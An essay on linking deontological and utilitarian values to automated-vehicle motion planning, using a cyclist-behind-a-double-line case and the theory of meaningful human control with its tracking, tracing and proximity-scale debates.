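# Linking deontological and utilitarian values to motion planning in automated vehicles through plans, intentions and actions

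## What a driving planner decides, and the gap between moral values and trajectories

An automated vehicle drives itself for some or all of a trip. Cameras and other sensors detect the road and the people on it, and the planner, a part of the vehicle's software, chooses a manoeuvre and a trajectory. A trajectory is the sequence of positions, headings and speeds the vehicle is meant to follow over the next few seconds. People instead judge driving as careful, reckless, lawful, rude or considerate, and moral philosophers have theories about what makes such judgements right. Research on the ethics of automated driving tries to make what people value in driving affect where a vehicle goes and how fast.

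### From the route to the steering wheel

Engineers usually split planning into layers. Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, describe three. Route planning finds a way through the road network from start to destination, using well-developed shortest-path algorithms and ignoring other traffic. Behaviour planning picks the manoeuvre (follow, change lane, yield), which requires some prediction of what nearby road users will do. Trajectory planning works out the exact motion that carries out the manoeuvre. Other sources use different names for much the same division. *Automated and Connected Driving* (2024) has mission, behavioural and motion planning, and *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) has path, behaviour and motion planning. A controller below these layers compares the vehicle's actual speed and steering angle with the desired ones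 and keeps correcting them by accelerating, braking and steering.

When a car comes up behind a slow cyclist, ethical questions arise in two layers of its planner. The behaviour layer chooses whether to pass or wait, and the trajectory layer chooses how closely and how quickly to pass.

Many planners handle the trajectory layer by generating a set of candidate trajectories and comparing them. They first reject any candidate that breaks a constraint, a condition that a trajectory must meet to be eligible. For example, they reject a trajectory that runs into a parked van or needs a sharper turn than the wheels can make. They then add up the costs of each remaining candidate and send the one with the lowest total to the controller. A cost is a number to be kept low, and a higher value for one cost can be offset by a lower value for another, so a planner can choose a slightly longer path if it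 is much smoother.

Hu and colleagues give the general form of the problem as an optimisation over $N$ time steps:

$$\text{minimise}\quad J_{end}(x_N) + \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} J(x_k,u_k)\quad\text{over } u_1,\dots,u_{N-1}$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x_k\in\Omega_{free},\quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k),\quad x_{min}\le x_k\le x_{max},\quad u_{min}\le u_k\le u_{max}$$

Here $x_k$ is the vehicle's state at step $k$ (for instance, its position, heading and speed), $u_k$ is the acceleration and steering at that step, $J$ is the cost of a step, $J_{end}$ is the cost of the final state, and $f$ is a model of how the vehicle responds to its controls. The labels "min" and "max" mark lower and upper limits, and $\Omega_{free}$ is the collision-free space. The planner can trade the terms in the first line against one another, but it must satisfy all the conditions in the second line.

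For a concrete planner, take the one that Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, run in simulation. It strings together short, pre-computed pieces of motion and searches for the path to the goal with the lowest value of

$$J_{path} = w_1 J_{length} + w_2 J_{smoothness} + w_3 J_{obstacle\ clearance} + w_4 J_{traffic\ rule}$$

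Engineers set the weights $w_1$ to $w_4$. A controller then recomputes acceleration and steering at every time step to follow the path the search returns, within the vehicle's physical limits. Normally, $w_4$ is so large that the search treats a forbidden lane much like an obstacle, and the car stays behind the cyclist. Temporarily lowering $w_4$ allows the search to return a path through the forbidden lane.

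A very large cost therefore acts much like a constraint, except that a long enough delay can outweigh it. If crossing the line adds 50 to the total cost and each second stuck behind the cyclist adds 1, the planner crosses once it expects to lose more than 50 seconds. If crossing adds 5,000, the planner crosses only when it expects to lose more than about 83 minutes. If the line is a constraint, it never crosses. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2014) describes a case where this matters, in which a tree branch blocks the lane and nothing is coming the other way. A reasonable person would cross the double yellow line to get around the branch, but a car programmed to follow the law would wait until somebody cleared it.

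Many recent systems replace these layers with one learned network. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, reserves the label "end-to-end" for systems in which training optimises the whole mapping from inputs such as camera images to a driving action or trajectory. Such a network can have plenty of internal structure, but it usually has no $w_4$ that an engineer can read or change. Any trade-off it makes between obeying the law and losing time was learned in training. Hu and colleagues report that critics call these models black boxes, and that in the field developers often restrict learning to the higher-level choices and keep a conventional method underneath as a safeguard. Explicit costs and constraints therefore remain in use, though they no longer account for everything a car does.

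### Two moral theories

Utilitarianism is the moral theory on which the right act is the one with the best total result for everyone affected. Since no driver can be certain of the outcome, the usable version of the theory weights each possible result by its probability. Goodall imagines a car that must collide with one of two other vehicles. A utilitarian car hits the one with the higher safety rating, because that does less harm overall. Most people would find this unfair to whoever bought the safer car. The choice also depends on how harm is measured. If the car minimises the cost of damage, Goodall points out, it will steer towards a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, since the helmet makes an expensive brain injury less likely.

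Deontology is the family of moral theories on which some acts are required or forbidden whatever their results. A driver who comes to a full stop at an empty junction only because she thinks she has a duty to obey the sign is reasoning this way. Goodall worries about deontology in a machine because rules need common sense and computers apply them literally. A car under a strict rule against harming humans might not brake before a crash, because braking would give its occupants whiplash. He expects automated vehicles to need a combination of moral theories. Moral duties are also different from traffic laws, though discussions of driving often confuse the two. A deontologist can hold that the duty not to endanger people outranks the duty to respect road markings, and can break the law with a clear conscience.

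Duties resemble a planner's constraints, and welfare resembles a cost with the sign reversed. Much engineering work starts from this resemblance, which is reasonable, but a constraint or cost need not express a moral value. A limit on steering angle is a constraint with no moral content, and a planner that minimises path length and jerkiness is not utilitarian just because it minimises a cost, since that cost need not include anyone's welfare.

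### Why the debate moved from crashes to ordinary driving

Much of the debate about applying these theories to cars has concerned the trolley problem. In the original, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the vehicle version, a crash is unavoidable and the software must determine who gets hurt. The best-known study is probably the Moral Machine, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project that found large differences between cultures in how people want automated vehicles to choose.

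Goodall argues that trolley problems are too easy because they contain a single decision and the consequences of each option are known. A real vehicle faces unknown consequences and uncertainty about both its surroundings and what others will do. It is unclear whether a principle that gives the right answer when one person will certainly die also does so when one person has a small chance of a broken wrist.

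A more technical worry is that a trolley case requires both an unavoidable crash and a vehicle with enough control left to determine whom it hits, and these conditions seldom occur together. If the brakes or sensors have failed, the car cannot choose. If everything works and the speed is low, there may be time to choose, but a passenger who hits a wall will probably survive while a pedestrian might not, so the possible harms are no longer equal as they are in the thought experiment.

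Ordinary driving is full of ethical choices. Goodall counts speeding as one, and crossing a yellow line to give a cyclist more room as another, because both shift risk from one person to another. He cites a figure of about 4.8 trillion kilometres driven by Americans each year, which gives many opportunities for such shifts. Krügel and Uhl (2022) argue in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that automated vehicles distribute risk between road users in regular traffic whether or not anyone designed them to, and that a simple policy such as braking does not avoid the problem.

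*Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) starts from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's discussion of crosswalks with limited visibility and turns across oncoming traffic. A car that slows down at such a crosswalk protects any pedestrian who might step out, but it also delays everyone behind it. Human drivers make this trade-off by feel at each crosswalk, while a manufacturer has to fix it in advance for every vehicle that runs the software, so a small difference in caution that hardly matters in one driver adds up over a fleet.

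Trolley cases are still useful because they isolate a single principle better than a messy street does. Their rarity is a weak objection, since rare events do happen over enough kilometres, and the software will do something when they do. The stronger reason to shift attention to everyday driving is that every weight like $w_4$ already encodes an everyday choice.

### A cyclist and a double line

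One everyday case recurs in the recent work. It comes from a real video, "Tesla following a cyclist", which Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-Drive*, credit to FSDEvolution. A Tesla running Full Self-Driving Beta, the company's driver-assistance software, comes up behind a cyclist on a fairly narrow two-way road. Double solid yellow lines forbid crossing into the opposite lane, which is visibly empty. The Tesla keeps following the cyclist.

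*Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) is unclear about which human driver overtakes. Its introduction says that a human driver intervenes and overtakes, which sounds like the Tesla's own driver losing patience, but its account of the experiment says that a driver ahead passes illegally. The difference matters a little, because only the first would show how the person inside the Tesla judged its driving.

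The researchers have built several versions of the scene. In the one Suryana and colleagues used for their interviews, the car is taking a commuter to an important meeting. The commuter will arrive on time, in 20 minutes, if the car keeps its speed, but the cyclist is going half as fast and there is no legal passing zone in sight. The simulated road in *Assessing the Alignment* has lanes 3.5 m wide, a 30 km/h limit and a cyclist at 5 km/h. CARE-Drive has 3 m lanes, a 50 km/h limit and a cyclist at 13 km/h. The dilemma differs somewhat between these two roads because, compared with driving at the limit, following the cyclist for a kilometre adds about ten minutes on the first and under three and a half on the second.

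What stays constant is the conflict of reasons, where a reason is a consideration that counts for or against an action. The passenger wants to arrive on time. The cyclist wants to ride safely and in comfort. The policymaker who had the lines painted wants everyone to keep to their own lane, for everyone's safety. Suryana and colleagues describe three things the car could do, and on their description each one fails exactly one person:

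| Option | Passenger's time | Cyclist's safe distance | Law on the double line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay behind the cyclist | Fails | Respects | Respects |
| Pass within the lane | Respects | Fails | Respects |
| Pass using the opposite lane | Respects | Respects | Fails |

The middle option is worse than it may sound, because the 3 m lane and 1.8 m car in CARE-Drive leave only 1.2 m of lane for the cyclist and the gap together.

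The first row is open to dispute. In *Assessing the Alignment*, Suryana and colleagues treat staying behind as a failure towards the cyclist as well as the passenger, because a car that follows closely for a long time makes the cyclist uneasy. CARE-Drive puts the onset of a cyclist's discomfort at 10 seconds of following and a driver's impatience at 15. If that is right, staying behind serves the cyclist only for the first few seconds, and after that it serves only the policymaker.

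### What a value leaves open

The gap between moral values and trajectories is that a value does not determine a trajectory and cannot be inferred from one.

Almost everyone accepts "do no harm", but the principle doesn't specify how many metres a planner should leave beside a cyclist, at what speed, or what it should do when an extra half metre means going further over the line. The numbers have to come from elsewhere, and sensible interpretations of "keep a safe distance" can differ. For CARE-Drive, Suryana and colleagues took the Dutch guideline of a two-second following distance, which is 7.3 m at the cyclist's speed, and rounded it up to 10 m for safety and realism. In the supervision study, Suryana and colleagues set the distance at which a cyclist feels that a car is too close at 8 m. A car 7.5 m behind would therefore satisfy the guideline but still be too close for the cyclist.

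Even with the numbers fixed, many trajectories fit the same value. The four candidates in *Assessing the Alignment* are passing with a small, medium or large gap, and not passing at all. Someone who cares about the cyclist's safety could accept the medium gap or the large one. The large gap gives the cyclist more room but takes the car further into the oncoming lane, so the choice depends on how much law-breaking the extra room justifies. Utilitarianism at least gives the engineer a reason to look for an exchange rate between the two, but it does not supply one. A given version of deontology specifies which duties exist but may leave their ranking to judgement.

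Suryana and colleagues associate putting safety and comfort ahead of strict rule-following with utilitarian reasoning, and a dominant weight on regulation with deontology. This seems fair as a first approximation, but waiting behind the cyclist fits both theories. A deontologist may wait because the line forbids crossing, and a utilitarian may wait because there could be a bend ahead or because a marking that everybody respects prevents enough injuries to justify the delays. The wide pass also fits both, since it may have the best total result and may also be what a driver owes to a vulnerable person she would otherwise be pressuring from behind. The Tesla's behaviour in the video is compatible with either theory, and also with software that has no moral theory and only applies a large penalty for crossing a yellow line.

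More precise moral principles would narrow the gap somewhat, but it is hard to imagine one precise enough to specify a steering angle. Suryana and colleagues propose linking moral values to motion through people's plans and intentions, such as getting to work safely or keeping to the rules. They draw on the idea of meaningful human control, which roughly means that an automated system should respond to the relevant human reasons. On their view, moral values first show up in these plans and intentions, which are more practical and can be used to evaluate a vehicle's motion.

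## How reasons connect values to plans, intentions and actions

A driver who has just steered left can explain why by saying that she was moving out, that she was passing a cyclist, that she had a meeting to get to, or that she takes her job seriously. All four answers can be true of the same movement. Philosophers of action, following Donald Davidson, call this the "accordion effect", because the description of an action can stretch to include more and more of the reasons behind it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, use this effect to relate people's values to what an automated vehicle does. Their account draws on older work about intentions, plans, norms and the task of driving.

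### Intentions, plans, norms and driving tasks

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe separated three kinds of intention, which differ in how closely they are tied to behaviour. When a person opens a door intentionally, the intention coincides with the action. When a person enters a flat with the intention of stealing, the intention accompanies the action. When a person intends to go to the cinema tonight, the intention comes before any action. Anscombe also thought that we use intentions to make sense of behaviour, and that physical explanations are better at identifying its causes. This view suits automated vehicles because we only need to ask whether some person's reasons make sense of how the car moves, without having to find an intention inside the software.

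Michael Bratman added plans to the account of intentional action. He distinguished intentions for the present from intentions for later, which Alfred Mele labelled proximal and distal. Distal intentions usually belong to larger plans, which let people coordinate their activities over time and with one another. Plans make this possible because they control behaviour, resist reconsideration to some extent, and push a person's other intentions towards consistency. A commuter who plans to be at work by nine does not reconsider the plan at every junction. She looks for a route that gets her there on time and turns down an errand that would make her late.

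Joseph Raz argued that rules and norms are reasons too, since they organise more immediate intentions much as plans do. A driver who accepts the rule about double solid lines does not decide anew what to do each time she meets one. Unlike one person's plan, a norm can be shared by a whole society.

The traffic psychologist John Michon (1985) divided driving into strategic planning (such as where to go), tactical manoeuvring (such as overtaking) and operational control (steering and braking). Higher levels constrain lower ones, much as in the layered planners of automated vehicles. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think that Michon's levels are useful but set too low a standard for control. If a car is under someone's control whenever it responds to that person's plans, manoeuvres or operations, a passenger who has only typed in a destination may count as controlling the trip, even if she understands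 little of what happens on the way. Software can also count as having operational control, although only a human can be held responsible for a crash.

### One scale for reasons and the people who hold them

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio match Michon's operational tasks to proximal intentions and his strategic tasks to distal ones. Beyond both, they add the norms and values that Michon left out. The result, which they call the proximity scale, orders human reasons by how closely they influence a system's behaviour. The scale is continuous, so any division into classes is a convenience, and only the relative position of two reasons matters.

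How proximal a reason is depends partly on time and partly on complexity. Time counts only in relative terms. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio imagine someone on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars away from a crater, with a delay of about 14 minutes. The intention to steer away is still the most proximal reason in play. A distal reason such as driving home is more complex and breaks down into simpler ones, such as taking a certain road, slowing for the crossroads and turning right. The intention to brake does not usually break down further.

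More complex reasons affect behaviour only through more proximal ones. For example, a belief that people should be safe on the road must first influence a rule or a plan, then a manoeuvre, then a movement. This is how the scale could connect values to motion.

People often have the distal reason without the proximal ones. Someone who takes a bus to work plans to arrive at a certain time but has no intentions about when to brake, because the driver forms those. In an automated car, the planner and controller do the equivalent job, so it makes sense to ask whether their output fits the passenger's plan.

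The scale also includes people outside the vehicle. Drivers and other users typically have more proximal reasons, while governments express more distal ones through laws. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio include designers and society, because roads, signs and traffic norms reflect people's intentions. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) groups vehicle designers with regulators and society as distal agents. On this view, lawmakers can share control of a vehicle if its behaviour responds to the law.

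### Tracking and tracing

The scale is a tool for applying an earlier theory from *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018). The phrase "meaningful human control" came from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many people agreed that humans should remain in control of lethal decisions, and responsible for them, but disagreed about what that involved. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took their answer from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that a person is responsible for an action only if the mechanism that led to it responds well enough to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with severe agoraphobia does not meet the first condition if she sees that she ought to go outside and help a stranger but is unable to do it. A brainwashed person does not meet the second, because his decision-making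 is not his own, even though it may respond well to reasons.

The tracking condition adapts the requirement about reasons to machines. A system under meaningful human control must "be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain responsiveness with Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which holds that a person knows something only if her belief would have been different had the facts been different. Similarly, a system tracks a reason only if its behaviour would change when the reason changed. The system must also track the relevant facts, because it cannot act on anyone's reasons about the world if it represents the world incorrectly.

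A car can comply with the law without tracking it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an image classifier that correctly distinguished wolves from huskies, but did so by detecting snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, a car that stays behind a cyclist at a double solid line tracks the law only if it would have behaved differently had the law been different, for example by passing where a broken line allowed it. If the software follows every slow cyclist regardless of the markings, the car complies only by accident.

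The "system" here includes the vehicle, the people involved, the road and the surrounding legal institutions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a car unable to deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if separate lanes keep cyclists out of its way. Changes to roads, as well as to software, can therefore improve tracking.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases such as drunk driving, where a driver too drunk to be in control at the time of a crash is still responsible because the crash traces back to the earlier choice to drink. Tracing can fail when different people hold these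 two kinds of understanding. Engineers may know a car's limits but assume that the driver is responsible, while the driver accepts responsibility but overestimates the car.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present tracking and tracing as necessary conditions for meaningful human control, but they do not think such control makes a system good. Their example is a commander who gains an advantage by knowingly using an autonomous weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. They hold that this case meets both conditions, because the weapon responds to the commander's reasons and the commander is clearly culpable.

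### From a value to a steering angle

*A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024) gives a driving example for each of four classes of reason: respecting regulations (moral), going home (strategic), overtaking (tactical) and steering (operational). With the moral class split into values and norms, the case of the slow cyclist and the double line looks like this:

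| Class of reason | In the cyclist case | Who typically holds it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value | People should be safe on the road | Society |
| Norm | Do not cross a double solid line | Lawmaker |
| Plan | Be at the meeting on time | Passenger |
| Tactical intention | Pass the cyclist, or wait | Driver, if there is one |
| Operational intention | Steer left, straighten, steer back | Driver, if there is one |

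The cyclist's own plan, to ride somewhere safely, sits at about the same distance from the car's movement as the passenger's.

Suppose the car passes. To give the cyclist enough room, it moves 2.5 m to the left over 30 m of road, following two equal curves in opposite directions. Each curve has a radius of about $30^2/(4 \times 2.5) = 90$ m. If the car's axles are 2.8 m apart, its front wheels have to turn by about 1.8 degrees. A tighter pass that moves only 1.5 m to the left over the same distance needs about 1.1 degrees. The wheel angles for a generous pass and an unpleasant one therefore differ by less than a degree.

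The chain of reasons works well for explaining an action. The wheels turned 1.8 degrees to move the car 2.5 m, the car moved 2.5 m to pass the cyclist with room to spare, and it passed because the passenger had a meeting. The chain is much less helpful for deriving actions from values, because the value doesn't determine the size of the gap and the passenger's plan doesn't determine whether to pass at all.

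This asymmetry arises because Anscombe, Bratman and Davidson were mostly explaining the actions of people who had already acted or decided, while a motion planner has to choose among possible future trajectories. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio acknowledge that they borrow the structure of practical reasoning for a new purpose, but that structure can help explain a choice without giving the planner a method for making one.

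### The 2016 Tesla crash

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio test the scale on a fatal crash. In 2016 a Tesla Model S was running on Autopilot when its sensors failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road. The car hit the lorry and the driver died. Autopilot was a Level 2 system, so it handled part of the driving while the driver had to stay alert and ready to take over. Tesla argued in its defence that the car had behaved within its limited capabilities and that the driver was not monitoring it properly, despite several warnings to take the wheel.

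Earlier discussions of the crash focused on tracing. The driver may have had too little training or experience to supervise such a car, and the name "autopilot" may have led him to trust the system too much. If so, he was not fully responsible, even though the rules made him the supervisor.

The tracking analysis begins with the driver's proximal reasons, to which the car responds well. It turns when the driver turns the wheel and returns control when the driver touches the controls. If the driver in 2016 had braked in time, the car would have stopped. But a car with no automation would also respond to these reasons, so Mecacci and Santoni de Sio consider more distal ones. The driver intended to give up operational control, as his long inactivity showed. He also intended to reach his destination safely. These intentions conflicted as soon as the car met something it could not handle while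 he was not watching.

They find that the car failed to respond to the more distal intention in two ways. It did not detect the lorry. Before that, it had not detected that the driver was not ready to intervene, so it did not slow down and stop in the emergency lane when he ignored its requests.

The analysis of the lorry adds little beyond the fact that the sensors failed. The analysis of the driver's inattention adds more, because the car carried out every command it received and still did not do what he wanted. It also supports the conclusion that more automation can mean more human control. A car that could pull over by itself would have been more automated than the 2016 Tesla and would have served its driver's intentions better.

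The crash is an easy case in one respect, because all the distal reasons supported the same outcome. Almost nobody disputes that the driver wanted to arrive alive, or that the car should have helped him do so. When the car is behind the cyclist, the distal reasons conflict, so the scale is harder to apply.

### What the scale leaves open

The claim so far is only that reasons can be ordered by how close they are to behaviour. In *Assessing the Alignment*, Suryana and colleagues go further and propose that meaningful human control "could be a conceptual bridge" between deontological or utilitarian values and a vehicle's behaviour. They cite Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who discuss values and norms in general and do not tie the scale to deontology or utilitarianism.

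The further claim does not follow from the ordering. "People should be safe on the road" can be at the top of the scale without anyone having settled whether safety is a duty owed to each person or a benefit to add up across everyone. If the driver behind the cyclist has a duty not to endanger him, squeezing past is wrong however late the passenger is. If safety is one part of a total, a slightly riskier pass might be acceptable when there is a long queue behind. The same value can therefore lead to different steering angles, so the moral theory has to come from somewhere other than the ordering.

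Suryana and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion. Their framework, which scores trajectories by weighting people's reasons, "does not encode ethical theories directly", and it does not specify which weights are ethically appropriate. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), which comes from the related interview study, recommends tracking human reasons as an alternative to rigid frameworks with predefined rules, and names utilitarian and consequentialist principles as examples of such rules. This creates some tension, because it is hard to see how tracking reasons can both replace utilitarian principles and put them into practice.

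One way to reconcile the two is to distinguish the roles a moral theory can play. It can be held by a person whose reasons the car tracks, such as a lawmaker who thinks of traffic rules as duties, or it can govern how the car's software chooses when people's reasons conflict. The scale can include the lawmaker's theory because it is part of what the lawmaker thinks, but the scale does not supply a theory for resolving conflicts.

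Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do sketch a procedure for conflicts, with two rules:

1. Act on a proximal reason unless it clashes with a more distal one, in which case set it aside.
2. Where several reasons pass that test, act on the most proximal of them.

They illustrate it with two drivers on a foggy night. Lucy insists on driving manually, and the car lets her until a wreck appears in her lane. It then takes over and steers around the wreck, because her plan to get home safely outranks her intention to drive straight on. John, on autopilot, comes to the same wreck and presses the accelerator to keep going. His car overrides him and pulls over so that he can help, because the legal duty to rescue is more distal than his intention to keep driving or his plan to go home.

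Under these rules, the car stays behind the cyclist while the line is solid, because the law is more distal than the passenger's plan. The line in effect becomes a constraint. But the result depends on where the reasons are placed on the scale. If the law exists to protect people, then safety is more distal than the law, and the car should cross under the same two rules if staying behind makes the cyclist less safe. People who disagree about whether the Tesla in the video was right to wait could both use the procedure. It also gives no answer when two reasons are about equally distal, as the passenger's wish to be punctual and the cyclist's wish to ride in peace seem to be.

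Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer the rules only as an example. They say that this policy favours safety and social rules over individual freedom, and that a different policy could give users more control. Which reasons a system should track "remains a normative question", and they expect reasonable people to disagree about it.

Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, accept that some illegal manoeuvres are justified, such as swerving over a solid line to avoid a collision. They object to programming cars to break traffic rules routinely because human drivers do, since that would let designers take over the legislators' role without a democratic mandate. A human driver who crosses the line can also be asked to justify it before a judge, and they doubt that this would work as well for a machine. Crossing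 the line to pass the cyclist is harder to defend than their example, because in most versions of the case it prevents no crash and mainly saves time. A designer who lowers the cost that the planner assigns to crossing the line changes how much the lawmaker's reason counts, even if no one describes it that way.

Reasons might not settle a decision even for a perfectly legitimate decision-maker. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that there is often no option that the reasons show to be best, even though the options are not equally good. This may be true for someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Kozlovski objects that giving each reason a value on the proximity scale assumes a common unit for measuring reasons, which may not exist.

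This objection seems a little unfair to the scale, because Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that proximity is relative, not absolute. Reasons can be ordered by their closeness to behaviour without a unit of moral importance. The objection has more force against the two rules, which turn closeness into priority, and against any system that turns reasons into numbers. Kozlovski discusses one possible response, which is to pick an acceptable interpretation of a vague standard, somewhat arbitrarily, and apply it. Engineers who set a cyclist's comfort distance at 8 m are arguably doing this already. Kozlovski points out that nobody has yet worked out how this approach would fit into the theory of meaningful human control.

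### Reasons that move people and reasons that justify

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, raises the more basic problem that the tracking condition is ambiguous about what a reason is. A motivating reason is what moves somebody to act, and on an influential view it is a state of mind made up of a belief and a desire. A normative reason is something that actually counts in favour of acting, and most philosophers take it to be a fact. In Veluwenkamp's example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If it will stay dry, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one.

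This distinction differs from the one between proximal and distal reasons. A driver can be wrong about whether turning right leads to the motorway exit, and also about whether getting home early will help her career. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, which applies the theory to AI agents that carry out tasks over long periods.

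Veluwenkamp observes that the intentions, plans, goals, values and norms on the proximity scale are not, strictly speaking, reasons. Researchers have tended to treat tracking as following what people intend or what motivates them, which he thinks is a mistake and a risky one. Suppose the driver behind the cyclist believes the opposite lane is empty and therefore intends to overtake, but a lorry is coming round the bend. A car that tracks her intention pulls out, whereas one that tracks her normative reasons stays behind the cyclist, provided its sensors detect the lorry.

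Veluwenkamp's main argument goes back to Fischer and Ravizza. A drug addict acts on an extremely strong motivating reason, but she cannot respond to the good reasons she has for stopping, which is why we say that she lacks control. If acting on motivating reasons were enough for control, she would have it. Since the theory of meaningful human control gets much of its appeal from accounts like Fischer and Ravizza's, Veluwenkamp concludes that tracking must concern normative reasons as well. He would keep the proximity scale but use it for proximal and distal normative reasons.

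The argument is persuasive, but it is hard to reconcile with the case of the commander who deliberately uses an unlawful weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that this case satisfies the tracking condition, even though the commander's reasons are bad. On Veluwenkamp's reading it presumably does not, because there was no good reason for the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thus separate the question of who controls a system from whether it is used well, while Veluwenkamp brings the two closer together, which makes "under meaningful human control" a term of stronger approval and a less neutral description.

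Kozlovski doubts that tracking only normative reasons gives the right result in ordinary cases. If a gambling addict tells his car to drive him to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund, his decision is terrible, but it is not obvious that the car should refuse. Kozlovski suggests combining Veluwenkamp's view with a proposal by Siebert and colleagues (2022) to define a system's moral boundaries in advance. Assessing the passenger's choice of destination could then fall outside the car's role. Veluwenkamp might reply that people's freedom to make their own choices is itself a normative reason for the car to obey. This would resolve the gambler's case, but it makes normative reasons harder to identify, because engineers would have to decide when a bad decision deserves respect.

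### Whether utilitarians can use the bridge

Veluwenkamp's second objection directly concerns the claim that the scale can accommodate utilitarian values. It depends on another distinction, between reasons tied to a particular person and reasons that are not. If I should visit my mother because she is *my* mother, my reason is agent-relative. If I should visit her because the visit would create a certain amount of happiness, my reason is agent-neutral, and visiting anyone else would be just as good if it made them equally happy. Classical utilitarianism holds that all moral reasons are agent-neutral, as do many other forms of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results. Deontologists usually accept some agent-relative reasons. For instance, they may say that I have a reason not to steal, even if my stealing would stop two other people from doing so.

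The argument then runs as follows:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. Tracking plays an important part in identifying that person.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, tracking cannot play that part.

Meaningful human control is therefore incompatible with any theory on which all reasons are agent-neutral. The second premise comes from supporters of meaningful human control. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, for example, write that identifying who holds a reason helps determine who is, or could be, in control. The third premise holds because an agent-neutral reason belongs to nobody in particular. If preventing an injury is a reason for the car's operator, it is equally a reason for its designer and everyone else, so finding that the car responds to it doesn't single anyone out.

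In the cyclist case, the table's last column therefore can't show whose reasons are in control, as it was meant to. To a utilitarian, the cyclist feels the fear of a close pass and the passenger loses the minutes, but everybody has a reason to prevent the fear and a reason to save the minutes. The table can still record who gains and who loses, and a planner can still use that information to choose a trajectory.

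Utilitarians can therefore still use the tracking relation to connect values to behaviour. A car can respond to the fact that a wider gap reduces expected harm, and change its behaviour when that fact changes, even if the reason belongs to no particular person. But utilitarians cannot use the same relation to assign responsibility. Suryana and colleagues mostly need the connection to behaviour, because they want to evaluate how the car behaves. The limitation is a problem for anyone who also wants to use tracking to determine who should answer for a crash.

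Veluwenkamp describes three responses to this problem. Supporters of meaningful human control could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but this would commit an engineering framework to one side of an old dispute in ethics and exclude many consequentialists. They could define tracking in terms of motivating reasons. These are states of mind, which always belong to someone, so responsibility would be easier to assign, but the framework would lose the support it gets from theories of individual responsibility. Or they could use tracing instead of tracking to assign responsibility, which Veluwenkamp finds the most plausible option. Tracking would then require only that a system respond to the relevant normative reasons and facts, whether or not those reasons are agent-neutral. The people to whom the system's actions can be traced would be responsible for those actions.

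Baum and colleagues defend a different reply. They consider someone who delegates work to an AI agent, such as a research leader whose software answers her email. Her reasons come from her roles. She must keep unpublished work confidential as a member of her institution, and she must make time for students as their supervisor. They argue that even if the moral basis of confidentiality is agent-neutral, it enters her instructions to the software as *her* obligation. We can therefore still identify her as the responsible person by tracking her role-based reasons. They accept that this limits the theory to cases where somebody has such a role.

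In the cyclist case, this reply helps with the lawmaker, the manufacturer and a driver who is supposed to supervise, because their roles come with obligations. It does not help much with the cyclist, who has delegated nothing to the car and bears no responsibility for its software, yet whose safety is among the most important things for the car to track. A utilitarian could also say that the roles alone determine who is responsible, which would bring the reply close to Veluwenkamp's preference for using tracing to assign responsibility.

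Deontologists avoid the problem of ownerless reasons, but they still have to say who holds a duty such as not endangering cyclists. In a fully automated car, the passenger may not be watching the road. If the duty belongs to the company that wrote the planner, the company has to decide what it owes cyclists before the car encounters any.

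## Judging an action plan by duty and by welfare

A company can start to work out how its cars should treat cyclists before it computes any trajectories. It can use symbols such as "overtake" or "brake" to describe what a car would do, then check that description against a moral principle. Researchers call this description an action plan, but some mean an action paired with the reasons for it, and others mean a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. Neither is quite a plan in Bratman's sense of a standing commitment, such as being at work by nine.

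### Reasons paired with an action

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, start from the idea that an action differs from mere behaviour because somebody has reasons for it. The reasons need not be good, but they must be coherent enough to explain the choice. In the case of an automated vehicle, that somebody is the designer of the software. Her action plan has the form

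$$C(a) \Rightarrow_a A(a)$$

where $a$ is the agent, $C(a)$ is her set of reasons and $A(a)$ is the action. The arrow means that she regards those reasons as justifying the action. Kim and colleagues then set three conditions that any ethical action plan must meet. All of them rest on the thought that if certain reasons justify an action for me, they justify it for anyone to whom they apply.

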